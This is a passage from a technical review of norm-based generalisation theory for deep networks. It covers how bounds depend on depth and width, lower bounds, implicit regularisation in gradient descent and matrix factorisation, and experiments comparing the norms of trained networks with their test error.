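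For ten layers the factor in brackets is about 4.7 instead of 1,024, and for 100 layers it is 12.8 instead of about 10^30. The reduction resembles the one for a finite class of K functions, where the factor is of order √(ln K) instead of K because large deviations are exponentially rare. A function that grows faster than the exponential might reduce the √L further, but the proof would then need a bound on the average of that function of ‖Σ sᵢxᵢ‖, which is difficult to obtain.

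A second version of the theorem uses Bartlett's limit on the l1 norm of each unit's incoming weights. If this norm is at most Aⱼ in layer j, and B bounds the largest coordinate of an input, then

complexity ≤ 2B · √(L + 1 + ln n) · A₁A₂…A_L/√m.

This version holds for any activation with σ(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it covers both ReLU and tanh. With five layers, 1,000 inputs and A = B = 1, about 5,200 examples bring the complexity down to 0.1. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's rate gives about 700,000 in the same setting, even with its constants left out.

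This peeling argument is still standard. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that analyses limiting norms instead of counting weights use it and allow any width under certain conditions on norms and depth.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, refined the theorem by also using the spectral norms sⱼ. Let R(d) be the product of the ratios sⱼ/Fⱼ over the first d layers, with R(0) = 1. Then

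complexity ≤ 15 · F₁F₂…F_L · (B/√m) · √(R(0) + R(1) + … + R(L−1)).

No ratio exceeds 1, so the sum is at most L. If every ratio is 1/2, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. It grows in proportion to L when nearly all the early layers have ratios close to 1, as in the chain, because the Frobenius and spectral norms of a single number are equal. The proof applies the exponential argument to several blocks of layers in turn instead of to the whole network at once. Because of the constant 15, Sellke's formula can give a smaller number than the earlier one only beyond about 140 layers, so the result is mainly of interest for how the bound grows with depth.

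### Cutting a deep network at a narrow point

Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound in which the depth L does not appear. The proof uses the fact that if a very deep network has a limited product of Frobenius norms, either one of its weight matrices is close to rank one or the network's output is close to zero.

Suppose, for example, that every activation is the identity and that every layer multiplies each coordinate by its own weight, with a Frobenius norm of 1. If each layer has two equal weights, both are 0.707, and ten layers shrink the signal to 0.707^10, or about 3%, of its original size. The signal survives many layers only if nearly all the weight in every layer is on the same coordinate.

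The ratio Fⱼ/sⱼ is at least 1 and equals 1 only for a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector. If the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ, the ratios of the first r layers multiply to at most P/Γ, so at least one of them is no larger than (P/Γ)^(1/r). For example, if P/Γ = 10, at least one of the first 50 layers has a ratio of at most about 1.047.

Replacing that layer by its best rank-1 approximation changes the network's output by at most

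B · s₁s₂…s_L · √(4 ln(P/Γ)/r).

With P/Γ = 10 and r = 1,000, this is about a tenth of the largest output the spectral norms allow.

A rank-1 layer passes on only one number, so the altered network consists of a network of depth at most r with a single output, followed by a function of one variable. The second part may contain hundreds of layers, but its Lipschitz constant is limited, so there are not many such functions once their values are rounded. For a slope of at most 1 on the interval from −R to R, we can count them by marking the interval at steps of ε and rounding the function's values to multiples of ε. Between neighbouring marks the rounded function goes up one step, goes down one step or stays level, so there are at most 3^(2R/ε + 1) possibilities, however many layers produced the function.

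The shallow part has a complexity of order √(r/m), by the square-root bound, and the replacement costs an error of order 1/√r. The two balance when r is about √m, and both are then of order m^(−1/4). With a margin γ, Golowich and colleagues obtain a complexity of order

(B · F₁F₂…F_L/γ) · min{ m^(−1/4), √(L/m) },

up to logarithms of m and P/Γ.

The depth-free term m^(−1/4) is smaller than √(L/m) only when L exceeds √m. Ignoring logarithms, that means more than about 224 layers for 50,000 examples and more than 1,000 for a million. The theorem also multiplies m^(−1/4) by (ln m)^(3/4), which raises the threshold for 50,000 examples to about 8,000 layers. The depth-free bound also shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with 4 times for the square-root bound. The square-root bound is therefore the useful one for networks of ordinary depth, and the depth-free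 bound mainly shows that a guarantee independent of both width and depth is possible.

Other depth-free bounds have different drawbacks. Limiting the spectral norms alone gives a bound of order B · s₁s₂…s_L/(γ m^(1/n)), because the whole network is a Lipschitz function of its n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, halving this bound would take 2^1000 times as many examples. The bound in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* is independent of both depth and width, but it grows exponentially with the norms.

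### The depth inside the spectral bound

Golowich and colleagues point out that the spectral bound also depends on depth through its correction term, [Σ(bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3)]^(3/2). When the reference matrices are zero, the (2,1) norm bⱼ satisfies bⱼ ≥ Fⱼ ≥ sⱼ, so each of the L terms in the sum is at least 1 and the correction is at least L^(3/2).

With 50,000 examples, the bound becomes vacuous at about 37 layers even if the product of spectral norms, the input length and the margin are all 1. The 2017 PAC-Bayes bound has a factor of at least √h · L^(3/2), so with 1,000 units per layer it is vacuous for networks of four or more layers. The table omits logarithms from every bound and constants from all but the square-root bound.

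| Bound | Norms it multiplies | Further factor | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeling (2015) | Frobenius | 2^L | 1,024 | 10^30 |
| Square-root bound | Frobenius | √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 | 4.7 | 12.8 |
| Depth-free bound, m = 50,000 | Frobenius | m^(1/4) | 15 | 15 |
| Spectral bound | Spectral | at least L^(3/2) | 32 | 1,000 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, h = 1,000 | Spectral | at least √h · L^(3/2) | 1,000 | 32,000 |

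The square-root bound has the smallest factor here, but it multiplies larger norms. Suppose that a ten-layer network has the same ratio F/s in every layer. The product of Frobenius norms then exceeds the product of spectral norms by the tenth power of that ratio, while the spectral bound contains the ratio only once, together with a factor between 1 and √h from the (2,1) norm. For layers of 1,000 units, the square-root bound is the smaller one only if F/s is below a value between 1.24 and 1.81, depending on that factor. A matrix with four equal singular values already has a ratio of 2. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions. The largest is the spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm.)

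Golowich and colleagues also derive a depth-free version of the spectral bound. In one case with Frobenius norms, the bound shrinks as m^(−1/8), where m is the number of training examples, so halving it takes 256 times as many examples.

### Whether the product of norms stays bounded

A bound without an explicit L is independent of depth only if the product of the norms stays the same as layers are added. Golowich and colleagues call this assumption quite restrictive in practice. If ten layers each have a Frobenius norm of 2, the product is 2^10 = 1,024, which equals the factor that their proof removed. With B = 1 and a margin of 1, the square-root bound on the complexity then falls below 1 only after about 23 million examples.

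A large product of norms doesn't loosen the bound if the margins grow with it, as they can in a chain whose weights are all 2. But the margins may not grow when the layers have higher rank. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) considers layers with a spectral norm of 1 and r equal non-zero singular values. Such a network can't stretch its inputs, so its outputs and margins are at most B. But each layer has a Frobenius norm of √r, and the bound requires a number of examples of order r^L. With ten layers, that is about a million examples for rank 4 and ten billion for rank 10.

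Ledent and colleagues use the rank directly in their own bounds. They replace the Frobenius norm with a sum of pth powers of the singular values, where p can differ from layer to layer. As p approaches 0, this sum approaches the rank, and the influence of the product of spectral norms disappears. The number of examples needed is then of order h · r · L², where h is the number of units per layer, r is the rank of each layer and L is the number of layers. With 1,000 units per layer, rank 10 and ten layers, this gives one million, whereas a bound based on the number of weights gives about 100 million. The bound now grows only with the square of the depth, but it depends on width again. The approach also relies on trained layers having approximately low rank, for which Ledent and colleagues cite a growing body of evidence.

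The product of spectral norms can also grow exponentially with depth. It is at least as large as the network's Lipschitz constant, and Than (2025) proves in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* that a single ReLU architecture contains infinitely many networks whose Lipschitz constants are exponentially large in the depth, and infinitely many whose constants are exponentially small. The proof doesn't establish which of these networks training finds.

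Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which may limit this growth. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If that standard deviation never falls below 10, the operation shrinks distances at least tenfold, and Than shows that several such layers can reduce the Lipschitz constant exponentially. The argument requires large variances, because dividing by a standard deviation below 1 can increase distances.

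Li and Xu's bound avoids this problem because each new layer adds a term to a sum instead of a factor to a product. The bound in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* has no explicit dependence on depth, but it is an open question whether a similar bound holds for much narrower networks. A proof would need to control those networks' Lipschitz constants near the starting weights.

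### Lower bounds

Better proofs cannot remove the product of norms in general. Golowich and colleagues show that the complexity of networks whose layers have Frobenius norms of at most F₁ to F_L can be as large as order B · F₁F₂…F_L/(γ√m), which matches how their upper bounds depend on the norms. If the spectral norms are limited instead, the lower bound gains a factor of √h, or about 32 for 1,000 units, so no bound that uses only spectral norms can be independent of width at this rate.

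This lower bound has limitations. For networks with several layers, the construction needs an unusual activation that does not act on each coordinate separately. It also uses networks with several outputs. Finally, a high Rademacher complexity does not prove that a learner needs many examples when the loss is bounded, as the error rate is.

*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* closes these gaps for two-layer networks with one output. If the inputs have enough coordinates, ReLU networks with spectral norms s₁ and s₂ can shatter a number of points of order (s₁s₂B)²h/γ² with margin γ, and a learner needs at least this order of examples in the worst case. This happens because an activation can remove the cancellation between signs that keeps a spectral norm small. For example, an h × h matrix whose entries are randomly +1/√h or −1/√h has a spectral norm below a constant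 however large h is, because the signs mostly cancel. Replacing each entry by its absolute value raises the spectral norm to √h.

The construction needs an activation with a kink at zero, like the ReLU. The same work proves that limiting the spectral norm is enough for sufficiently smooth activations and for some convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image.

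Limiting a sum of norms, as weight decay does, leaves a worse dependence on depth. If the squared Frobenius norms of the layers add up to 4L, an average of 4 per layer, the product of the norms can reach 2^L. By the cube construction of Neyshabur and colleagues, the number of examples needed can then also be about 2^L, up to logarithms, which is about a million with 20 layers and 10^12 with 40. They conclude that an exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable under such limits, even for a limit on the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. However, if the squared norms add up to at most L, the product cannot exceed 1 and the argument no longer gives exponential growth.

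The same construction, applied to Bartlett's limit A on each unit, shows that the number of examples needed can be as large as order A^L, up to logarithms. The l1 theorem of Golowich and colleagues gives an upper bound of order A^(2L) · (L + ln n). For a fixed A above 1, the number of examples needed can therefore grow exponentially with depth.

### When a norm can replace depth

For Frobenius norms, both bounds depend on Q = B · F₁F₂…F_L/γ. The depth-free bound requires on the order of Q⁴ examples, up to logarithms, and the square-root bound requires on the order of Q²L. Norms can replace depth in these guarantees if Q stays bounded as the network gets deeper. This condition is severe because a single-output network cannot have a margin above B · s₁s₂…s_L, so Q is at least the product of all the ratios Fⱼ/sⱼ. To keep Q at 10 or less with 100 layers, these ratios must have a geometric mean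 of at most 1.023, which means that in an average layer one direction must account for more than 95% of the squared norm.

Sellke's refinement does not relax this condition. Every term in the sum is at least 1/Q, so the sum is at least L/Q. The bound, after division by the margin, is therefore at least of order √(QL/m). If the sum stays constant while layers are added, Q must grow at least in proportion to L, which increases the bound by more than removing the √L factor reduces it.

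Under Bartlett's l1 limit, layers can have high rank without making the bound grow exponentially with depth, provided that each unit relies on a few inputs or has very small weights. A layer that copies 1,000 inputs has a Frobenius norm of about 32, but each of its units has an l1 norm of 1. Adding 100 such layers to a two-layer network leaves the product of the l1 norms unchanged and raises the factor √(L + 1 + ln n) only from 3.1 to 10.5. Units with many active inputs, however, can have large l1 norms. If a unit's 1,000 weights are equal and have an l2 norm of 1, their l1 norm is about 32.

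Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, study what depth adds under this kind of limit. In their classes, the incoming weights of every hidden unit above the first layer have an l1 norm of at most 1, and for ReLU networks the resulting norm is the path norm. In many cases their complexity bounds grow only mildly with depth. For ReLU networks with a single input, they prove that the functions networks of any depth can compute under the limit all lie in a fixed multiple of the two-layer class, so the two-layer complexity bound holds at every depth, up to that constant. Neyshabur and colleagues asked in 2015 whether more layers could keep reducing the norm that a function requires. For one input and this norm, depth can reduce it by at most a constant factor.

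The limit rules out functions that oscillate quickly. For example, 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of peaks, so ten copies in a row produce 512 peaks with only two hidden units per layer. But each copy multiplies the path norm by 6, not counting the constants, so ten copies bring it to about 60 million. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that, with any number of inputs, deep ReLU networks of limited norm cannot oscillate quickly along any straight line through the input space. They conclude that some of the advantages usually credited to depth come from rescaling that compounds from layer to layer rather than from applying the activation many times.

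## Does ordinary training behave as if a norm limited the network?

The bounds on width and depth guarantee a small generalisation gap only if the trained network has small norms relative to its margins, and they do not show that training finds such a network. An ordinary training objective measures only how well the network fits the examples, and engineers can leave out weight decay. Experiments on width in 2014 suggested that something in training limits a network's capacity anyway.

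### Adding units after a perfect fit

In 2014, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro published *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, for which they trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the images shrunk to 100 pixels. They used SGD with no penalty on the weights and compared networks of increasing width. On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or about 3,500 weights, were enough to label all 50,000 training images correctly. More units could not reduce the training error further, so a theory based on counting weights predicts that they would only raise the test error. Instead, the test error kept falling as the networks grew, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples, which on MNIST happens at about 455 units.

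To rule out the possibility that wider networks did better only because they could represent the true pattern more closely, the researchers replaced the labels. They trained a network with 4 hidden units (16 for CIFAR-10) on all the images, including the test images, and changed every label to match its predictions. Any network with at least that many units can represent these labels perfectly. They then trained networks of different widths on 2,000 of the relabelled images. As width increased, the test error kept falling even after the training error had reached zero. The same happened when they changed 5% of the labels at random, although the wide networks were large enough to memorise the wrong labels.

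Training on all the examples at every step gave almost the same results, so the randomness of SGD was not responsible. Weight decay improved the test error slightly, but larger networks still did better than smaller ones. Neyshabur and colleagues proposed that the optimisation itself tends to find solutions of low complexity, perhaps low norm, and that extra units make simpler solutions available. They did not identify the measure of complexity, so these experiments are stronger evidence against measuring complexity by the number of weights than for any particular norm.

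### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The architecture, the number of weights and the training settings stayed the same. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

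| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

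For the Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the number of weights is the same in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points and cannot explain a gap of 14. The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of all networks of this shape have the same problem. The Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1 because the networks can match random labels. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability as an explanation, because it depends on the training algorithm and not on the labels. Uniform stability is a strict form of the stability that Hardt and Recht use for linear classifiers.

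The result also holds on a larger scale. An Inception network fitted random labels on 95% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, which span 1,000 categories.

Even a small network has enough weights to memorise a dataset. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights can fit any labels on m distinct examples with n inputs. The proof projects the examples onto a line where no two coincide. Every hidden unit uses this projection with its own threshold, so that the first example activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. We can then choose the output weights one at a time, because each example activates exactly one unit that the earlier examples did not. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 2,352 inputs each, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

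Explicit weight decay does not account for the difference either. Without data augmentation, switching off weight decay lowered the Inception network's test accuracy only from 86.03% to 85.75%. With weight decay on, the Inception and fully connected networks still fit random labels perfectly, though AlexNet did not.

These experiments don't rule out explanations based on the trained network's norms and margins, because those can differ between true and random labels. Bartlett and colleagues found such a difference in normalised margins. But Zhang and colleagues doubted that the norm-based bounds of 2015 explained their results.

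### What gradient descent prefers

The proposed explanation is implicit regularisation, which is clearest in linear regression. With more weights than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Each step of SGD adds a multiple of one training input to the weight vector w, so if training starts from zero, w is always a combination of training inputs. Once w fits the data exactly, any other exact solution is w + v, where v is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w. That solution's squared length is ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so SGD has found the exact solution with the smallest l2 norm.

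Zhang and colleagues computed such a minimum-norm solution for MNIST using a kernel method, which is a linear predictor in a space of transformed inputs. It misclassified 1.2% of the test images. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, which picks out edges and textures, the error fell to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. They concluded that the minimum norm is only a small part of the explanation for generalisation. Their comparison leaves out the length of the inputs, which also enters the linear bound and can change with preprocessing. Still, it shows that the better of two ways to represent the data need not have the smaller norm.

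In classification, the usual logistic loss never reaches zero, and a classifier that labels every training example correctly can always lower the loss further by scaling up its weights. The norm therefore grows without limit during training, so it is more useful to study the direction of the weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys results on this direction, most of which concern gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For linear classifiers, the direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which is also the support vector machine solution. Convergence can be extremely slow, because the distance to that direction shrinks only as 1/ln T after T steps.

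The corresponding result for deep networks covers ReLU networks without skip connections and without constants above the first hidden layer. If the training loss becomes small enough, the direction of the weights converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example. This is the closest that theory comes to showing that ordinary training behaves as if a norm limited the network. However, the KKT conditions hold not only at every optimum but also at some points that are not even local optima. According to Vardi, the implicit bias of networks with skip connections is not well understood.

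The norm that training favours can also depend on the architecture and the starting weights. In certain linear networks whose weight matrices are diagonal, training for regression favours a small l1 norm if the starting weights are tiny and a small l2 norm if they are large.

### Weight decay as an l1 penalty

Neyshabur and colleagues use the link between weight decay and the l1 norm, which comes from rescaling ReLU units, to compare two training problems for a two-layer network with one output. Suppose that hidden unit i has incoming weights of l2 norm aᵢ and an outgoing weight vᵢ. The two problems have the same solutions, up to rescaling of the units:

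- minimise the training loss + (λ/2) · Σ(aᵢ² + vᵢ²), which is weight decay of strength λ;
- minimise the training loss + λ · Σ|vᵢ|, with every aᵢ at most 1.

Rescaling each unit until aᵢ = |vᵢ| reduces its share of the first penalty to λaᵢ|vᵢ|, the smallest value that rescaling can give. For instance, a unit with a = 4 and v = 1 adds 8.5λ to the penalty, but only 4λ after rescaling to a = v = 2.

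Rescaling again so that aᵢ = 1 leaves the product aᵢ|vᵢ| unchanged and gives the penalty of the second problem. Allowing aᵢ < 1 makes no difference, because the outgoing weight would have to be larger to compensate.

The second problem amounts to selecting hidden units from all possible units with incoming norm at most 1, while penalising the total size of their output weights. Neyshabur and colleagues use an earlier result that some optimal selection always has at most m + 1 units, where m is the number of training examples. A network with more than m hidden units can therefore reach the same optimum as an infinitely wide one. Beyond that size, width does not affect the optimum, much as it does not appear in the bounds. This result concerns exact minimisers and does not guarantee that gradient descent finds one.

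### Rank against norm in matrix factorisation

Neyshabur and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy to networks whose units are all linear. A two-layer network of this kind multiplies its input by a matrix W = W₂W₁. Its width limits the rank of W, which is the number of independent directions in the matrix's outputs. Limiting the Frobenius norms of the two factors instead limits the trace norm of W, the sum of its singular values, because

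trace norm of W = the smallest value of ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) over all ways to write W as W₂W₁,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.

Minimising a loss under a rank limit is usually intractable, but limiting the trace norm instead makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is a global one. A trace-norm limit also allows many factors as long as their total influence is limited, which Neyshabur and colleagues considered realistic. If training a neural network implicitly limits a norm in a similar way, this could explain both why the network generalises and why local search succeeds.

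Researchers tested the analogy on matrix completion, in which a learner sees some entries of a matrix and predicts the rest. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on the two factors of the predicted matrix, starting close to zero, finds the completion with the smallest trace norm even without a penalty.

Razin and Cohen (2020) address this question in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* with a 2 × 2 matrix whose rows are (x, 1) and (1, 0), where the learner has to fill in x. The trace norm is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 2. The rank is 2 for every x, because the determinant is always −1, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as x grows. At x = 10, its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Minimising a norm would therefore keep x bounded, while bringing the matrix ever closer to rank 1 would push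 x to infinity.

The outcome depends on the sign of the determinant. Razin and Cohen prove that the determinant of the learned matrix keeps its initial sign if the steps are infinitely small and the starting weights of neighbouring layers are suitably balanced. If the determinant starts positive, x times the lower-right entry must always exceed the product of the other two entries. When each observed entry is within 0.01 of its target, that product is at least 0.99² and the lower-right entry is at most 0.01 in absolute value, so x must exceed 98 in absolute value. As the training error goes to zero, the absolute value of x goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

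The theorem holds for factorisations with two or more layers, but it covers only starting weights with a positive determinant, which common random initialisation gives half the time. Razin and Cohen's proof that the training error reaches zero covers only two layers with a particular starting point, and they support the other cases with experiments. In those experiments, x grew as the loss fell, but with finite steps and starting weights the growth eventually slowed.

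A less extreme version of the example shows why training would do this. If the observed 0 is 0.1 instead, the completion with the smallest trace norm has x = 0.1 and trace norm 2. The only completion of rank 1 has x = 10 and trace norm 10.1. By the same determinant argument, training from a positive determinant must end with x at 10 or above. If the true matrix has rank 1, as one hopes when completing a matrix from few entries, the correct solution has about five times the smallest possible norm.

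Later work suggests that neither norm nor rank describes every case. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, treat each row and column as a point and each observed entry as a link between its row and column. When the links connected all the points, two-layer factorisations with small starting weights consistently learned a matrix of the lowest possible rank. When the points formed separate groups and every entry within each group was observed, training found the smallest trace norm. In other disconnected cases it usually found neither. In one 3 × 3 example, adding a single observation that linked two groups switched the result from the smallest trace norm to the lowest rank. The observed positions in Razin and Cohen's example are connected, so its preference for low rank fits this pattern, although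 Bai and colleagues assume that observed entries are not zero.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to networks with non-linear units. Vardi reports that for a single ReLU unit trained from zero initial weights on squared error, no non-trivial function of the weights describes exactly which solution training prefers. But if training reaches a perfect fit, the l2 norm of the weights is at most twice the smallest possible, so a small norm is a fair approximate description in this case. The bias towards low-rank weight matrices doesn't always carry over either. Work that Vardi surveys found no such bias in two-layer ReLU networks trained on small datasets with squared error.

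*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measurement for networks that are too complicated for such proofs. The gradient of the loss is often not zero when training stops. If the weights minimised the loss plus some penalty, the penalty's gradient would exactly cancel the loss gradient. The method therefore takes a candidate penalty, such as λ times the squared l2 norm, and chooses the λ that brings the two gradients closest to cancelling. It recovered known l1 and l2 penalties. It also recovered the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression, which agrees with Bartlett's view that early stopping keeps weights small. The paper also uses the method to estimate the l2 effect in deep networks of dropout, which switches off random units during training. A close match between the gradients does not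 prove that training with the explicit penalty would produce the same network.

### Double descent measured by norm

As a model grows, its test error often falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described this pattern, known as double descent, in 2019. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out the curve of test error against the norm of the weights instead of their number. They analysed linear regression and random-feature regression, which uses a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values while training sets only the output weights.

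One would expect the norm to peak where the error does. With as many features as examples, usually only one set of output weights fits the data exactly, and these weights may have to be very large to reproduce the noise in the labels. Adding a feature without changing the existing ones allows new solutions and keeps all the old ones, since the new weight can be zero. The smallest norm among the exact solutions can therefore only fall or stay level as the model grows.

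Wang and colleagues find that double descent disappears when they plot test error against the norm. For models too small to fit the data exactly, the curve is still U-shaped. For larger models, the error rises with the norm, almost in a straight line if there is little explicit regularisation. Adding features to a large model lowers both its norm and its test error, as a norm-based account of generalisation predicts.

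However, the curve turns back on itself, so a small model and a large model can have the same norm, and the large one then has the lower test error. The norm therefore does not determine the test error by itself, even in this simple setting. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the l2 norm is the best measure of capacity. Random-feature regression also does not train the hidden layer.

### Small norms and short programs

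Even if training favours small norms, this helps only when some small-norm network fits the data. A common explanation for why real tasks would meet this condition is that small-norm networks are simple and real-world patterns tend to be simple too.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that this explanation has a gap. Classical theorems connect generalisation with the capacity of a class, which does not depend on whether its members are simple. A class of ten very complicated functions has low capacity, while the class of functions sin(αx), with one adjustable number α, has infinite VC dimension. Whether an individual function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. They conclude that calling a low-norm network "simple" presents an assumption about the task as if it were a general principle.

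The norm-based bounds partly answer this objection. Some versions hold for every norm limit at once, so the measured norm of a single network does give a guarantee. But that guarantee comes from the limited capacity of the whole class of networks with that norm, and a vacuous guarantee does not explain why the network generalises.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, makes the link with simplicity more precise by comparing networks with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. The size of the smallest circuit that approximates a function is a measure of how hard the function is to compute. For residual networks, Jacot defines a complexity R. In its simplest form, R is the sum over all weights of

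|weight| × (how strongly the output responds to that weight).

Suppose we delete connections at random and scale up the rest to compensate. An informal calculation shows that about (R/ε)² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of its original value. Bartlett used a similar sampling argument to replace a million hidden units with 400. A more complicated version of R makes the argument rigorous and implies that networks with small R have small circuits. Conversely, Jacot shows how to turn small circuits for sufficiently regular functions into networks with small R.

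The two directions do not match exactly, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows a million. Unlike the norm that weight decay penalises, R weights each connection by its effect on the output.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a tighter result for the ordinary norm, but for an unusual kind of network. These networks can run any program because they apply the same layers as many times as necessary, and every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ. Let N be the sum of |weight|^p over all weights, divided by δ^p. For p = 2, N is the squared l2 norm in units of δ². The smallest N with which such a network can compute a function is approximately K/log₂K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length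 in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The ratio of the smallest N to K/log₂K tends to 1 as K grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Each non-zero weight is at least δ in absolute value and so adds at least 1 to N, which means the network has at most N non-zero weights. A program can list them using about log₂N bits for each position, or N log₂N bits in total. The other half turns a program of K bits into a network by storing it in the positions of weights of size δ within a large table of zeros. Each position carries about log₂K bits, so about K/log₂K weights are enough. The two halves come into agreement slowly as K grows. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂K is about 50,000, but the table in Musat's construction needs about 375,000 non-zero weights.

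Because there are few short programs, Musat obtains a generalisation bound that does not involve width or depth. The generalisation gap is at most about √(N log₂N/m), ignoring smaller terms. With N = 10,000 and a million examples this is 0.36, and for a network that fits the training data perfectly the bound on the error improves to 0.13. The bound holds whether or not the task is simple, but it becomes useful when a short program fits the data, which is an assumption about the task. The equivalence with program length applies to the best possible network, and Musat does not show that training finds it.

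Musat's result blurs the distinction between the size of the weights and the size of the network, because at fixed precision a limit on the norm also limits the number of non-zero weights. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, the norm depends only on how many there are. The bound then amounts to counting only the non-zero weights, like Baum and Haussler's result for networks in which most weights are exactly zero. The limit on their number can also be very weak in practice. An ordinary 32-bit number can be as small as about 10^−38 without being zero, and with δ that small, a realistic norm allows practically any number of non-zero weights.

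Norm-based bounds of Bartlett's kind do not require any weights to be zero. The earlier linear predictor, with a million weights of 0.001 each, has an l2 norm of 1. For inputs of length at most 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity of the class of all predictors with that norm is at most 0.01. With δ = 0.001, however, N is a million, and listing the weights as in Musat's proof takes about 20 million bits, so a bound based on that list would need more than 20 million examples.

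## Do the norms of trained networks track their test error?

If norms explain why some trained networks generalise better than others, networks with larger norms relative to their margins should usually have larger generalisation gaps. Norm-based bounds should also shrink about as fast as the test error as the training set grows. Since 2019, researchers have tested both predictions on large collections of trained networks.

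### More data, larger norms

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on different numbers m of MNIST images, using SGD with a batch size of 1. They stopped training once a network classified 99% of its training images correctly with a margin of at least 10. The norms are comparable because all the networks reach the same margin.

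The test error fell as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples. Over the same range, the l2 distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m. The spectral bound and the PAC-Bayes bound of 2017 both contain this product divided by √m. That ratio grows as m^0.5, and the distance terms in the bounds add to the growth. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both bounds grew as m^0.68 or faster. Ten times as many examples therefore cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

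A better proof might tighten a bound that is too large by a constant factor, but a bound that grows while the error falls has the wrong trend. Bounds based on the number of weights are also vacuous for such networks, but they at least fall as 1/√m.

The result depends on the training set-up, as the growth rates show:

| Set-up | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | m^0.68 or faster | m^(−0.43) |
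| Same networks, γ set to the median margin | m^0.48 or faster | m^(−0.43) |
| Batch size 32 | m^(−0.23) | m^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^(−0.066) at best | m^(−0.35) |

With larger batches or a shallow network, the bounds stop growing, but they fall much more slowly than the error. Setting γ to the median margin slows the growth, but half the training examples then count as errors, so the bound on the error rate can't fall below 50%. The bounds also grew at other widths, as m^0.94 with 128 units per layer and as m^0.79 with 2,000.

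With m fixed at 16,384 training images, reducing the batch size also raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches make the training steps noisier, which moves the weights further without harming accuracy.

Other experiments fit this explanation. Two networks that start from the same weights end up further apart as m grows if they train on different samples, or on the same images in a different order. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that test error stayed the same along the straight line between the weights of two networks trained on different samples. So some of the distance seems to have little to do with how well the network has learned.

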